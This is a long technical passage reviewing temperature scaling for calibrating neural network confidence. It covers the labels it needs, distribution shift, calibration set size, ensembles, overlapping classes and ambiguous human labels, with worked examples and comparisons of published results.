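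If we could find the right temperature without labels, we could also find the accuracy without labels, because the right temperature makes average confidence equal to accuracy, and we can compute average confidence from unlabelled inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this is impossible in general. Even if we knew the full source distribution, including labels, and the distribution of target inputs, we could not determine the accuracy on the target task. We would also need an assumption about the shift that fixes how the target inputs relate to their labels. Every method that doesn't use target labels therefore depends on such an assumption, whether or not it is stated.

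### Why training examples do not work

The training set has labels, but a large network is right on nearly all the examples it trained on, so its high confidence is justified only on those examples.

Suppose the model in the example is right on 99.5% of its training examples and 80% of new ones. Fitting the temperature on the training set gives 0.57, which raises the model's confidence from 95.3% to 99.5%. Its confidence on new examples should fall to 80%, so fitting on the training set can make overconfidence worse.

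Any labelled examples that the network did not train on avoid this problem, and the same examples can also be used for other purposes. Guo and colleagues allow the calibration set to be the same set used to choose training settings. Berta and colleagues use the loss after temperature scaling to decide when to stop training, and they fitted the temperature and measured that loss on the same validation examples. On 65 tabular datasets, this worked as well as cross-validation, which uses separate examples for fitting and measuring, perhaps because temperature scaling fits only one parameter.

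### The same-distribution assumption

Guo and colleagues assume that "the training, validation, and test sets are drawn from the same distribution", but only the validation and test sets need to match for the temperature to be right. Fitting the temperature matches the model's probabilities to the outcomes in the validation set, and the match also holds on the test set if both sets have the same joint distribution of logits and labels. A hospital that buys a network trained elsewhere can therefore calibrate it with its own labelled scans.

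The labelled scans used to fit the temperature should be a random sample of the scans the network will be used on. If a hospital has labels only for cases hard enough to need a second opinion, the network will be less accurate on them than on its usual cases, and the fitted temperature will probably be too high.

Garg and colleagues describe two standard kinds of distribution shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each class given an input stays the same. Under label shift, the class frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The relation between inputs and labels can also change in other ways, for instance when a new disease causes an already known symptom.

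Garg and colleagues give an example in which the same unlabelled data fit both covariate shift and label shift, with a different error rate under each. A simpler, invented example shows what this means for the temperature. Suppose scans differ only in whether they show a shadow, and the model predicts "ill" if there is a shadow and "healthy" if there isn't, always with a logit gap of 3. At the first hospital, half the patients are ill, and a shadow appears in 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. The model is right 80% of the time, so its best temperature is 2.16. At a second hospital, only 36% of scans show a shadow, compared with 60% at the first, and none of the second hospital's scans are labelled.

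| What differs at the second hospital | Patients who are ill | Accuracy | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies: fewer patients are ill, but illness looks the same | 10% | 72% | 3.18 |
| Inputs: fewer scans show a shadow, but a shadow means the same | 35% | 83% | 1.89 |

The unlabelled scans are the same under both explanations, but the best temperature is higher than at the first hospital under one and lower under the other. If the meaning of a shadow can also change, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. Scanning more patients would not help, because more unlabelled scans give a more precise description of the inputs but don't show which of their possible relations to the labels is the true one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point about a related problem, choosing sets of classes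 that contain the right answer with a given probability.

A change in the inputs alone leaves the best temperature unchanged if one temperature is right for every kind of input. Otherwise, the fitted value depends on the mix of inputs. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya, a model that reads a text and picks one of several listed options. Questions with three to five options needed a temperature of 0.75, on top of the one already built into the model, while questions with eleven or more needed 4.20. The best single value for their pool of 1,065 questions was 2.43, but it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.073 to 0.173, and a different mix of questions would have given a different value. The 4.20 is uncertain because the stored probabilities were rounded, some of them to zero, and other ways of handling the zeros gave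 2.25 and 2.84. All three values are well above 1.

A change in class frequencies alters the best temperature and creates an error that no temperature can remove. At the second hospital, where 10% of patients are ill, a temperature of 3.18 sets every confidence to 72%, which matches the overall accuracy. But only 25% of the patients the model classifies as ill are ill, while 98% of those it classifies as healthy are healthy. Correcting this error requires adding a constant to one of the logits, which temperature scaling cannot do.

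When the relation between inputs and labels changes, the best temperature can rise or fall by any amount without any detectable change in the inputs. Citing earlier measurements, Garg and colleagues note that in practice, networks calibrated on source data are rarely calibrated on a new domain.

### How many labels are needed

A calibration set is a sample, so the fitted temperature has a sampling error. If the model in the first example has a true accuracy of 80%, its accuracy on 100 random labelled inputs has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Sample accuracies one standard error below and above the true value, 76% and 84%, give temperatures of 2.60 and 1.81. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is about 1.3 points and the temperature range narrows to between 2.04 and 2.29. About a third of samples give temperatures outside these ranges. Halving the standard error takes four times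 as many labels.

The same calculation works for logits that vary. If the scaled probabilities are right, the standard error of the inverse temperature is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nV}}$$

where $V$ is the average variance of the logits under the scaled probabilities. This is the second derivative of the loss, which the previous section used to show that the loss is convex. In the example $V$ is 9 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 1.44, so 100 labels give an inverse temperature of 0.46 with a standard error of 0.08. Inputs on which the scaled model is almost certain have a small variance and add little information.

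Users care about the resulting error in confidence, which in this example equals the error in the sample accuracy. With 100 labels, that is typically about 4 points, a great improvement on the original gap of 15 points. But if a model's confidence was already within 1 point of its accuracy, a temperature fitted on 100 labels would usually make its calibration worse. Guo and colleagues found no improvement in such a case even with 1,097 calibration documents. On the Reuters news dataset, their network had an ECE of 0.85% before temperature scaling and 0.91% after, a difference small enough to be noise.

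Experiments that vary the size of the calibration set are consistent with this. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* used synthetic data for which the best temperature is known.

A 2026 paper found that the error in the fitted inverse temperature shrank as the calibration set grew from 128 examples to 8,192, across 500 trials at each size. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) refitted the temperature of an image network on random subsets of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The average ECE on a fixed test set was 0.011 with all 5,000 images and 0.024 with 250.

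In *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021), Tomani, Cremers and Buettner found that temperature scaling still worked well when they cut the usual calibration sets to as little as a tenth of their size, which left 1,250 images for ImageNet and 500 for CIFAR-100. Benchmark calibration sets are large by the standards of many applications. Guo and colleagues used sets ranging from 872 sentences to 25,000 images.

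Results with far fewer labels are harder to interpret. Khan and Misri fitted a separate temperature for each group of synthetic questions, which were labelled by a language model. The ECE, averaged over the groups, fell from 0.143 to 0.089 with only ten labels per group, and to 0.078 with up to 320. Much of the early gain came from one group whose confidence was 22 points too high, where even a rough temperature helps. Later gains are hard to see in the average because one group had only 25 questions, on which a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of nearly 0.2 by chance. *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation* (2026) proposes a more flexible method but recommends ordinary temperature scaling, or its ensemble version, when fewer than about 100 labelled examples are available.

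Mozafari and colleagues fitted the temperature five times at each of several calibration set sizes, for four combinations of network and dataset, and found the fit unstable on small sets. They also argue that temperature scaling fails on very accurate networks because these make too few errors, but their evidence for this is weaker. For a network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling gave a temperature of 3.23 and left the ECE at 6.0%. However, their calibration set of 2,000 images would contain about 160 errors, which should be enough to determine the temperature to within a few percent. Their own method gave a temperature of 1.94 and a lower test NLL (0.271 compared with 0.301), so the optimizer used for temperature scaling may have missed the minimum.

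Wrong labels cause a different error, which a larger calibration set does not reduce. Suppose the two-class model is right 95% of the time, but an annotator flips 10% of the labels at random. The model then appears to be right on 86% of the examples, and the fitted temperature is 1.65 instead of 1.02. Mozafari and colleagues corrupted between 10% and 50% of the labels in their calibration sets and found that temperature scaling was sensitive even to the smaller amounts. They mention that cheap labels from non-experts are a temptation in medicine, but errors in such labels can make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

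### Calibration sets without errors

If a small calibration set contains no errors, the fitted temperature goes to zero, as described earlier. With 20 labels and a true accuracy of 95%, this happens 36% of the time. The table shows the possible results for the model with a logit gap of 3, whose best temperature is 1.02.

| Errors among 20 examples | Probability | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|
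| 0 | 36% | Approaches 0 |
| 1 | 38% | 1.02 |
| 2 | 19% | 1.37 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 1.73 or higher |

In the first row, the model ends up 100% confident in every answer, although one in twenty is wrong, so its NLL on new data is infinite. To keep the chance that the model makes no errors on the labelled set below 5%, the set needs to contain about 3 divided by the error rate examples. That is about 60 labels at 95% accuracy and 300 at 99%.

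Laya made only one error in the group of 25 questions. Khan and Misri estimated the uncertainty of each temperature by refitting it on random resamples of the same questions, and about 36% of such resamples would omit that error. The 95% interval for this group ran from 0.20, the lowest value their program could choose, to 0.88. For a group of 681 questions, it ran from 0.64 to 0.82.

A temperature of zero is occasionally correct. Mattei and Loureiro point out that the inputs may fully determine the labels, and the network may have learned the rule perfectly. A small labelled set can't show whether this has happened or the network was lucky, because a network with an error rate above 10% could still plausibly get 20 answers in a row right.

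Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence. In the example, this leaves the confidence at 95.3%, which happens to be almost right. But the rule also prevents temperature scaling from correcting underconfident networks, such as the ConvNeXt model described earlier.

Berta and colleagues instead use a form of Laplace smoothing, which mixes the scaled probabilities with equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

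$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,p_k(T) + \frac{1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

Here $n$ is the number of calibration examples. The mixture keeps the order of the classes, so it preserves accuracy, and it still allows confidence to rise. With two classes, it caps confidence at 97.6% for 20 examples and 99.95% for 1,000. In the error-free case above, it reduces the expected NLL on new data from infinity to 0.21, close to the 0.20 that the best temperature would give. Berta and colleagues found that smoothing slightly lowered the average NLL on their tabular benchmark.

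## The case for judging new methods against temperature scaling

Temperature scaling takes almost no effort or compute, so a more complicated correction has to beat it to be worth using. Two networks may also differ in negative log-likelihood (NLL) or expected calibration error (ECE) only because training left their logits on different scales, and fitting a temperature to each removes such a difference. A researcher who compares them at the default temperature of 1 may credit a new training method with an improvement that temperature scaling alone could have provided. Both arguments for using it as a baseline assume that labelled examples from the target task are available, as they are in most benchmarks.

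### The 2017 comparison

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with five other corrections on 19 combinations of network and dataset. Fifteen were image classifiers, on six datasets including bird species, car models and house numbers, and four were text classifiers. Two of the five corrections were vector and matrix scaling. The other three change probabilities directly. Histogram binning groups the calibration examples by predicted probability and replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its group. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and Bayesian binning into quantiles (BBQ) averages over many possible groupings.

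The table gives ECE in percent, with 15 bins, for six of the 19 cases.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | No convergence | 4.36 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 | 4.34 |
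| Cars, ResNet-50 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 | 1.74 |
| 20 News, three-layer text network | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 | 3.60 |
| Reuters, three-layer text network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.75 |

Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in ten of the 19 cases. Guo and colleagues wrote that it beat every other method on the image tasks, but their results contain five exceptions among the 15 image networks. The gaps are small, and the largest is 0.6 points, on Cars. On each of the four text tasks, some other method had a lower ECE.

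Some of those lower ECEs came with higher classification error. Histogram binning raised the error from 14.3% to 16.2% on Cars, from 20.1% to 25.1% on 20 News, and from 22.3% to 48.1% with the ImageNet ResNet. On Reuters, vector scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling and also reduced the error, though only by three mistakes in 2,189 documents.

Temperature scaling's advantage is clearer on NLL, which reflects both accuracy and calibration. It lowered the NLL of all 19 networks, even on Reuters, and beat all three binning methods every time. Vector scaling did about as well, with a lower NLL than temperature scaling in ten cases, a higher one in eight and a tie in one. The two never differed by more than 0.023.

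Vector scaling can fit a different multiplier for every class, but Guo and colleagues found that the fitted multipliers were nearly identical, which made the method more or less equivalent to temperature scaling. They concluded that the miscalibration of networks is "intrinsically low dimensional". This is good evidence that the classes in these datasets did not need different temperatures, but it does not show that all *inputs* need the same one, because vector scaling, like temperature scaling, applies the same correction to every input.

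Matrix scaling also includes temperature scaling as a special case, yet it left the CIFAR-100 ResNet worse calibrated than no correction did. It had 10,100 parameters to fit on 5,000 images, and about a million parameters on ImageNet. These failures come from overfitting, so they don't show whether the underlying error is simple. Mattei and Loureiro note that later researchers made matrix scaling competitive by regularising it carefully.

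### Cost and convenience

On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues found that histogram binning and isotonic regression took about ten times as long to fit as temperature scaling, vector scaling at least 100 times as long, and BBQ about 1,000 times as long. Temperature scaling takes only a fraction of a second, so even the slowest of these methods is practical for someone who fits it once. Speed alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer temperature scaling, although it makes the method an easy baseline to ask for.

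Simplicity matters more, since the rest of the system stays the same. Besides scikit-learn, TorchUncertainty, TorchCal and AutoGluon all include temperature scaling. It leaves the predicted classes unchanged, which no other linear correction guarantees for every possible input, so a team doesn't have to retest its model's accuracy. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes temperature scaling as a strong baseline that adds almost no overhead, but warns that a calibrated model can still be confidently wrong when the data shift.

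A baseline should also give the same result whoever runs it. The NLL has a single minimum in the temperature, so two groups with the same logits and labels should get the same temperature. The results of matrix scaling, by contrast, depend on how strongly each group regularises it. Some temperature scaling programs miss the minimum, however, which makes every new method compared with them look better than it is. Berta and colleagues traced part of the problem to how L-BFGS, a common optimiser, chooses its step sizes.

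### The part of the loss that recalibration removes

The argument about comparing models has a mathematical basis. As described earlier, the expected value of a proper score such as NLL is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. Berta and colleagues express both in terms of what a correction can achieve. Let $f$ be the model and $g$ any function that turns its probabilities into new ones. They prove that

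$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g \text{Loss}(g \circ f)$$

$$\text{calibration error} = \text{Loss}(f) - \min_g \text{Loss}(g \circ f)$$

where $g \circ f$ is the model followed by the correction. The best possible $g$ replaces each prediction with the true class frequencies among all the inputs that receive this prediction. Calibration error is then exactly the loss that a correction of the outputs can remove. Refinement error remains after any such correction, and reducing it takes a better model.

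The sum can be misleading. In an invented example, two models classify images into two classes. Each model gives all its predictions the same confidence and is equally accurate whichever class it predicts.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | NLL | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 99% | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| B | 85% | 85% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |

Model B has the lower NLL, but only because A is overconfident. A temperature of 2.1 lowers A's confidence to 90% and its NLL to 0.33, while temperature scaling does not improve B. A is therefore the better choice for anyone who can fit a temperature, though B gives better probabilities if there are no labels and the models must be used as they are.

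Temperature scaling uses only one family of functions $g$, so with unlimited data the remaining loss is at least as large as the refinement error. The two are equal if a single temperature removes all the miscalibration, as with the normally distributed logits described earlier. A wider family would in principle come closer, but with a finite calibration set, a sufficiently flexible $g$ could memorise the labels and bring the measured loss to zero. Berta and colleagues therefore use temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, to estimate refinement error in neural networks.

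The same reversal can happen between two stages of one training run. In *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024), a network trained on a version of CIFAR-10 with noisy labels had its lowest uncorrected loss, 1.04, after about 10 passes through the data. By pass 30, that loss had risen to 1.19. After corrections that included temperature scaling, the later version had the lower loss, 0.89 compared with 0.93 for the earlier one. Temperature scaling can't explain all of this reversal, because the corrections also reduced classification error, which temperature scaling never does.

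### Rankings that depend on the temperature

Ashukha and colleagues found similar reversals among ensembles, which average the probabilities from several networks or from several random variations of one network. A deep ensemble trains the same design repeatedly from different random starting points. Methods that need less computation train one network and vary it at test time. For example, dropout switches off random parts of the network, and variational inference draws the weights from a fitted probability distribution. Ashukha and colleagues trained 1,024 networks for the deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and another 50 for ImageNet.

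They scored the methods by log-likelihood, which is NLL with the sign reversed, so higher is better. The ranking of the methods, and sometimes the top method, changed with the temperature. On CIFAR-10, dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation lost much of their apparent advantage over a single ordinary network after temperature scaling. The single network then came close to all three on three of the four network designs they tested. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles moved into first place on two of the designs, but only after scaling.

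Data augmentation gave the most striking result. In test-time augmentation, each member of the ensemble receives its own randomly cropped and flipped copy of the image. On ImageNet this made deep ensembles more accurate but lowered their log-likelihood at the default temperature, so it seemed to damage the probabilities. Ashukha and colleagues then fitted a temperature to each version, with these results for NLL (lower is better):

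| Networks in the ensemble | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.823 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| 50 | 0.788 | 0.739 |

After temperature scaling, augmentation helped ensembles of ten or more networks but still harmed ensembles of five, so the temperature was not the only problem for small ensembles. Ashukha and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to the severe crops customary for ImageNet. Milder crops avoided this, but the researchers point out that severe crops followed by temperature scaling can give a better final result.

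"Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning" concludes that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only at each model's best temperature, a score it calls the calibrated log-likelihood. This score doesn't penalize a model for errors that temperature scaling would remove. Across the paper's experiments, its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95, compared with above 0.86 for the ordinary log-likelihood. So the ordinary score partly reflected badly chosen temperatures, in addition to accuracy. The high correlation also means that on these benchmarks the calibrated score adds fairly little information beyond accuracy.

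Ashukha and colleagues used the new score to calculate how many independently trained networks an ensemble would need to match each method. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, averaging 100 samples from either dropout or variational inference was equivalent to an ensemble of 1.4 networks. On ImageNet, 50 samples from the Laplace approximation were equivalent to a single network.

The calibrated log-likelihood requires labels from the target task. Ashukha and colleagues took them from the test set, which they split in half. This is a fair way to measure, because they never scored an image with a temperature fitted on its own label. But for CIFAR they used 5,000 labelled test images to fit each temperature, and someone without such labels can't produce the model that the result describes. The study also covers only test data from the training distribution and explicitly excludes corrupted images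 and inputs from other domains, so its rule is for benchmarks without distribution shift.

### Testing new training methods

Many papers propose to improve calibration during training, with a different loss or optimiser. The baseline for such a method is ordinary training followed by temperature scaling, and the method's advantage over it sometimes disappears. *OrthoGrad Improves Neural Calibration* (2025) compares the standard optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, with a variant designed to stop a network from reducing its loss merely by scaling up its outputs. On CIFAR-10 the variant had a slightly lower ECE, 0.161 compared with 0.168, but after temperature scaling both had an ECE of 0.015 and a Brier score of 0.034. The best temperatures were 2.66 for the variant and 2.80 for the standard optimiser. The paper treats the lower temperature as a sign of better calibration, which is true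 of the uncorrected networks, but in this test the new optimiser had no measurable benefit after temperature scaling.

Berta and colleagues cite a more general result from 2021, in which Wang, Feng and Zhang showed that changing the training loss can improve calibration before a post-hoc correction but not after it.

Temperature scaling can also match a method designed for a particular application. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) adds a calibration penalty to the training of networks that mark regions in medical scans. Temperature scaling calibrated the networks about as well as one version of the penalty, without changing the overlap between predicted and true regions. The paper still gives good reasons to calibrate during training. Researchers can train on every labelled scan instead of keeping some back for calibration, which matters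 where scans are scarce, and they can add temperature scaling afterwards for a further gain.

A training method passes the test if it keeps its advantage after the correction, and some researchers now check this routinely. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) compares a new training method with ordinary training and six other alternatives. It applies to each five post-hoc corrections, the simplest of which is temperature scaling.

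### How to scale an ensemble

An ensemble can have one temperature or a separate one for each member. Wu and Gales (2021) showed in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that an ensemble of well-calibrated members isn't necessarily well calibrated itself.

The table shows the results of averaging the probabilities of three two-class networks in an ensemble. Each network is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence, and the example assumes that their errors are independent.

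| Members' predictions | Share of inputs | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 80% | 98.5% |
| Two against one | 48% | 60% | 80% |

Overall the ensemble is right on 89.6% of inputs, but its average confidence is only 70.4%. In real ensembles the members tend to make the same mistakes, so the gap is smaller, but an ensemble of calibrated members is still underconfident whenever it is more accurate than its members are on average. No member gives the ensemble's top class more probability than it gives its own top class, so the ensemble's confidence can't exceed the members' average confidence, which equals their average accuracy if they are calibrated. In the example, applying a single temperature of 0.31 to the averaged probabilities corrects nearly all of the underconfidence, raising the two confidences to 98.8% and 78.6%.

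In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) compared ways of fitting the temperature for ensembles of four or eight members, on four tasks covering images, graphs, tabular data and news articles. Individual scaling fits a separate temperature to each member. Joint scaling applies one temperature to every member before averaging, and chooses it to minimise the ensemble's NLL. They found joint scaling preferable. On CIFAR-10, individual scaling improved the members' calibration but made the ensemble's ECE worse.

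Both methods can change the ensemble's predictions, because a temperature changes how strongly a confident member influences the average. Rahaman and Thiéry's *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) describes a third method, "pool-then-calibrate", which averages first and then applies a temperature to the result, leaving every prediction unchanged. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that it gave almost the same NLL and ECE as joint scaling, although they compared the two using only one random seed. Since the methods perform so similarly, guaranteeing unchanged predictions is a good reason to average first.

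The gains from joint scaling were often modest. It improved ECE on three of the tasks but could worsen it on the graphs. It also needs labelled examples for calibration, which are then unavailable for training. On CIFAR-10, the jointly scaled ensemble had an error of 4.1% when Fredsgaard and Schmidt held out 1% of the training images, and 4.7% when they held out 20%. They generally got the best results by holding out 1% to 5%.

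For a small dataset, 1% is too little. On the graph task it came to about 33 examples, and joint scaling raised the average error from 19.2% to 25.2%. Slight changes in the weighting of the members can't explain such a large increase. The average and its spread are what one would expect if one of the ten runs had fitted a negative temperature, which reverses every prediction in a two-class task. Restricting the temperature to positive values would prevent this.

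Fredsgaard and Schmidt also tried ending the training of all members once the whole ensemble's NLL stopped improving. Temperature scaling then brought no significant further benefit.

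## The case against using it as the reference

Some critics of temperature scaling as a baseline say that a single temperature corrects too little, so a new method can beat it and still be poor. Others say that fitting the temperature takes labelled target examples, which the people who need calibrated confidence often lack. Using those labels also makes the baseline unfairly hard to beat for methods that do without them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to models that make fast decisions, lists both limitations: a single temperature cannot correct errors that differ between domains or classes, and the calibration set must match the data the model is used on.

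### Classes that overlap

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, looked for conditions under which temperature scaling provably fails and a change in training succeeds. In their simplest case, each of $K$ classes occupies an interval of length 1 on a line. The intervals overlap in pairs, and the pairs lie far apart. An input in an overlap is equally likely to belong to either class, so the correct probabilities are 50% for each of those two classes and zero for the rest. The general theorem allows inputs of any dimension. It requires that the classes be roughly equally frequent and that a fixed fraction of them each overlap with a limited number of others.

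The theorem covers networks that meet two conditions. First, the network must fit its training data completely, meaning that on every training example the logit of the labelled class exceeds all the others by more than $\log K$, while the other logits stay within a fixed range of one another. Second, the logit of the labelled class must change little close to the example. Chidambaram and Ge looked for this behaviour in trained image networks. On CIFAR-10 training images, the highest logit averaged 14.6 and the second highest 0.4. The average gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class barely changed as they sampled points farther from each image.

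They also give temperature scaling more help than it could get in practice, by choosing the temperature with full knowledge of the true class probabilities. They measure error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the network's, averaged over inputs. For almost any draw of the training data, this error is still at least

$$c\,\left(1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{K}\right)\log K$$

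where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is the share of each interval that lies outside the overlap. The error therefore grows without limit as the number of classes rises, at the same rate as the error from giving every class an equal probability.

Suppose a network sorts photographs into 100 classes made up of 50 pairs, such as crow and raven, and nobody can tell the two classes in a pair apart from a photograph. The network has memorised its training images. For each new photograph, it gives a logit of 10 to the label of the most similar training image and 0 to the other 99 classes. The table shows its probabilities for a photograph that most resembles a training image labelled "crow".

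| Probabilities | Crow | Raven | Each other class | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Network at a temperature of 1 | 0.996 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 4.31 |
| Network at its best temperature, 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 2.30 |
| Equal for every class | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.91 |

Raven should get half the probability, but its logit is the same as those of the 98 irrelevant classes, so it gets the same probability as each of them at every temperature. A separate temperature for each image would fail for the same reason. Matrix scaling could in principle succeed, because it can add part of the crow logit to the raven logit, but it would have to learn every such pair from the calibration set. With 10,000 classes, the error at the best temperature rises to 4.61.

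At its best temperature, the network in the example has 50% confidence and is right 50% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Its probabilities for the other classes are still wrong, but ECE doesn't measure them. In this example, those errors don't matter to someone who only needs to know how far to trust the top prediction.

The training change that succeeds is a form of Mixup, which trains a network on weighted averages of examples and averages their labels with the same weights. A blend of 70% of a crow image and 30% of a raven image gets the label 70% crow and 30% raven. Where the two classes overlap, many different blends land in the same place, and the best prediction there gives substantial probability to both birds and almost none to anything else. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the error then stays below a constant, however many classes there are, under further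 assumptions about the data, such as wide spacing between unrelated classes. For inputs with $d$ dimensions, their proof also requires blending $d+1$ examples at a time, which is impractical for images. They conjecture that ordinary Mixup, which blends two examples, is enough for neural networks.

Their experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem. They trained networks on three image datasets with and without Mixup, and created overlap by relabelling a share of each class's images as another class. On CIFAR-100 without any relabelling, temperature scaling lowered the ordinary network's negative log-likelihood (NLL) from 6.02 to 5.50, while Mixup's was 2.46. But a very high temperature gives each of the 100 classes a probability of about 1%, and so an NLL of about 4.61. A fit that reached its minimum should have done at least about that well, unless the calibration images were very unlike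 the test images. In all nine combinations of dataset and relabelling, scaling lowered the NLL by about 9%, which is roughly what a temperature of 1.1 would do to a very overconfident network. The fitting program probably stopped far short of the minimum, so the results don't show how Mixup compares with a correctly scaled network.

Defenders of the baseline can also question the theorem's conditions. If the network in the example gave raven a logit of 8 instead of 0, a temperature of 1.4 would reduce the error to 0.30. The failure therefore requires a network that has learned nothing about which classes resemble each other. Chidambaram and Ge note that they trained without the weight decay and data augmentation used in earlier studies, where temperature scaling helped much more. But if a network does memorise overlapping classes, a new method could beat temperature scaling and still give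 poor probabilities, so a fair test would also include Mixup.

### Labels on which people disagree

Some inputs have no single right label. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and careful readers often disagree. If 70 of 100 people choose "follows", a benchmark normally records only that answer. Fitting a temperature to such labels rewards confidence near 100%, although only 70% of people chose that answer.

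Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured the effect on two datasets that keep each person's answer. CIFAR-10H has about 51 answers for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and ChaosNLI has 100 for each pair of sentences. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the spread of human answers, then compared their Brier scores against that spread. The comparison covered three image networks on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each of two parts of ChaosNLI, for a total of nine configurations.

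| Data | Brier score gap between the two temperatures |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.002 to 0.003 |
| ChaosNLI, sentences from the SNLI dataset | 0.045 to 0.053 |
| ChaosNLI, sentences from the MNLI dataset | 0.074 to 0.134 |

The temperature fitted to single labels did worse than the one fitted to human answers in all nine cases, by a mean of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. The temperature fitted to human answers was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high.

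Both sides of this comparison use one number and differ in the labels, so it can't show that one number is too few, despite the paper's title. Dogah also fitted isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, in both ways and again found a gap in every configuration. For language, the gap was at least as large as the one for temperature scaling.

The two temperatures also differed in more than the labels used to fit them. Dogah fitted the single-label temperature by NLL on a separate validation split. The temperature fitted to human answers had the advantage of coming from half of the test examples, and Dogah also chose it by Brier score, the measure used in the final comparison. For DistilBERT, the smallest language model, on the MNLI sentences, the single-label temperature left an ECE of 0.241 even when measured against majority labels, while the temperature fitted to human answers left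 0.041. A temperature fitted to majority labels from the same test examples should have done much better than 0.241, so part of the gap probably comes from the change of examples.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, avoided this problem by fitting both temperatures on the same calibration examples. Their Brier gaps on ChaosNLI were 0.017 and 0.020, smaller than any that Dogah found for language, although the models were different. The effect on confidence was still large. The table gives ECE in percent, measured against randomly drawn human answers.

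| Data and model | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to all human answers | Fitted to one random answer per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10H, Vision Transformer | 4.48 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | 10.55 | 3.22 | 2.82 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa | 11.63 | 3.45 | 3.20 |

The last column is the most useful for anyone collecting labels. One person's answer is weak evidence of how divided people are on a particular image. But if 1,000 images each divide people 70 to 30, and one random person labels each image, about 300 answers will go against the majority, and the fitted temperature depends only on such totals. A calibration set therefore needs no more answers than usual, as long as a randomly chosen person labels each example and nobody replaces the answers with a majority vote.

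More flexible corrections did not make up for using majority labels. Dirichlet calibration, which fits a full matrix, had a higher ECE than temperature scaling in seven of Tao and colleagues' eight combinations of data and model, and a temperature that varied with the input had a higher ECE in all eight. But a single temperature can also be too restrictive. On one set of skin images with simulated answers from nine dermatologists, temperature scaling fitted to those answers left an ECE of 9.8%, compared with 1.8% for isotonic regression fitted to the same answers.

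The right labels depend on what the confidence is meant to estimate. Individual answers are needed to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen doctor would agree, and majority labels to estimate the chance that a panel's majority would. A single temperature can't serve both purposes. In a synthetic example from Tao and colleagues, fitting to majority labels lowered the ECE against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised it against individual answers from 6.3% to 9.6%.

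### Labels that users do not have

The other objection is that fitting a temperature to the target task works well but is often impractical, because it needs labels. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, point out that people often use language models on new tasks that have no labelled data, and write that temperature scaling with labels from the test task "cheats". Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, add that labelling data for mathematics or medical diagnosis takes experts and time.

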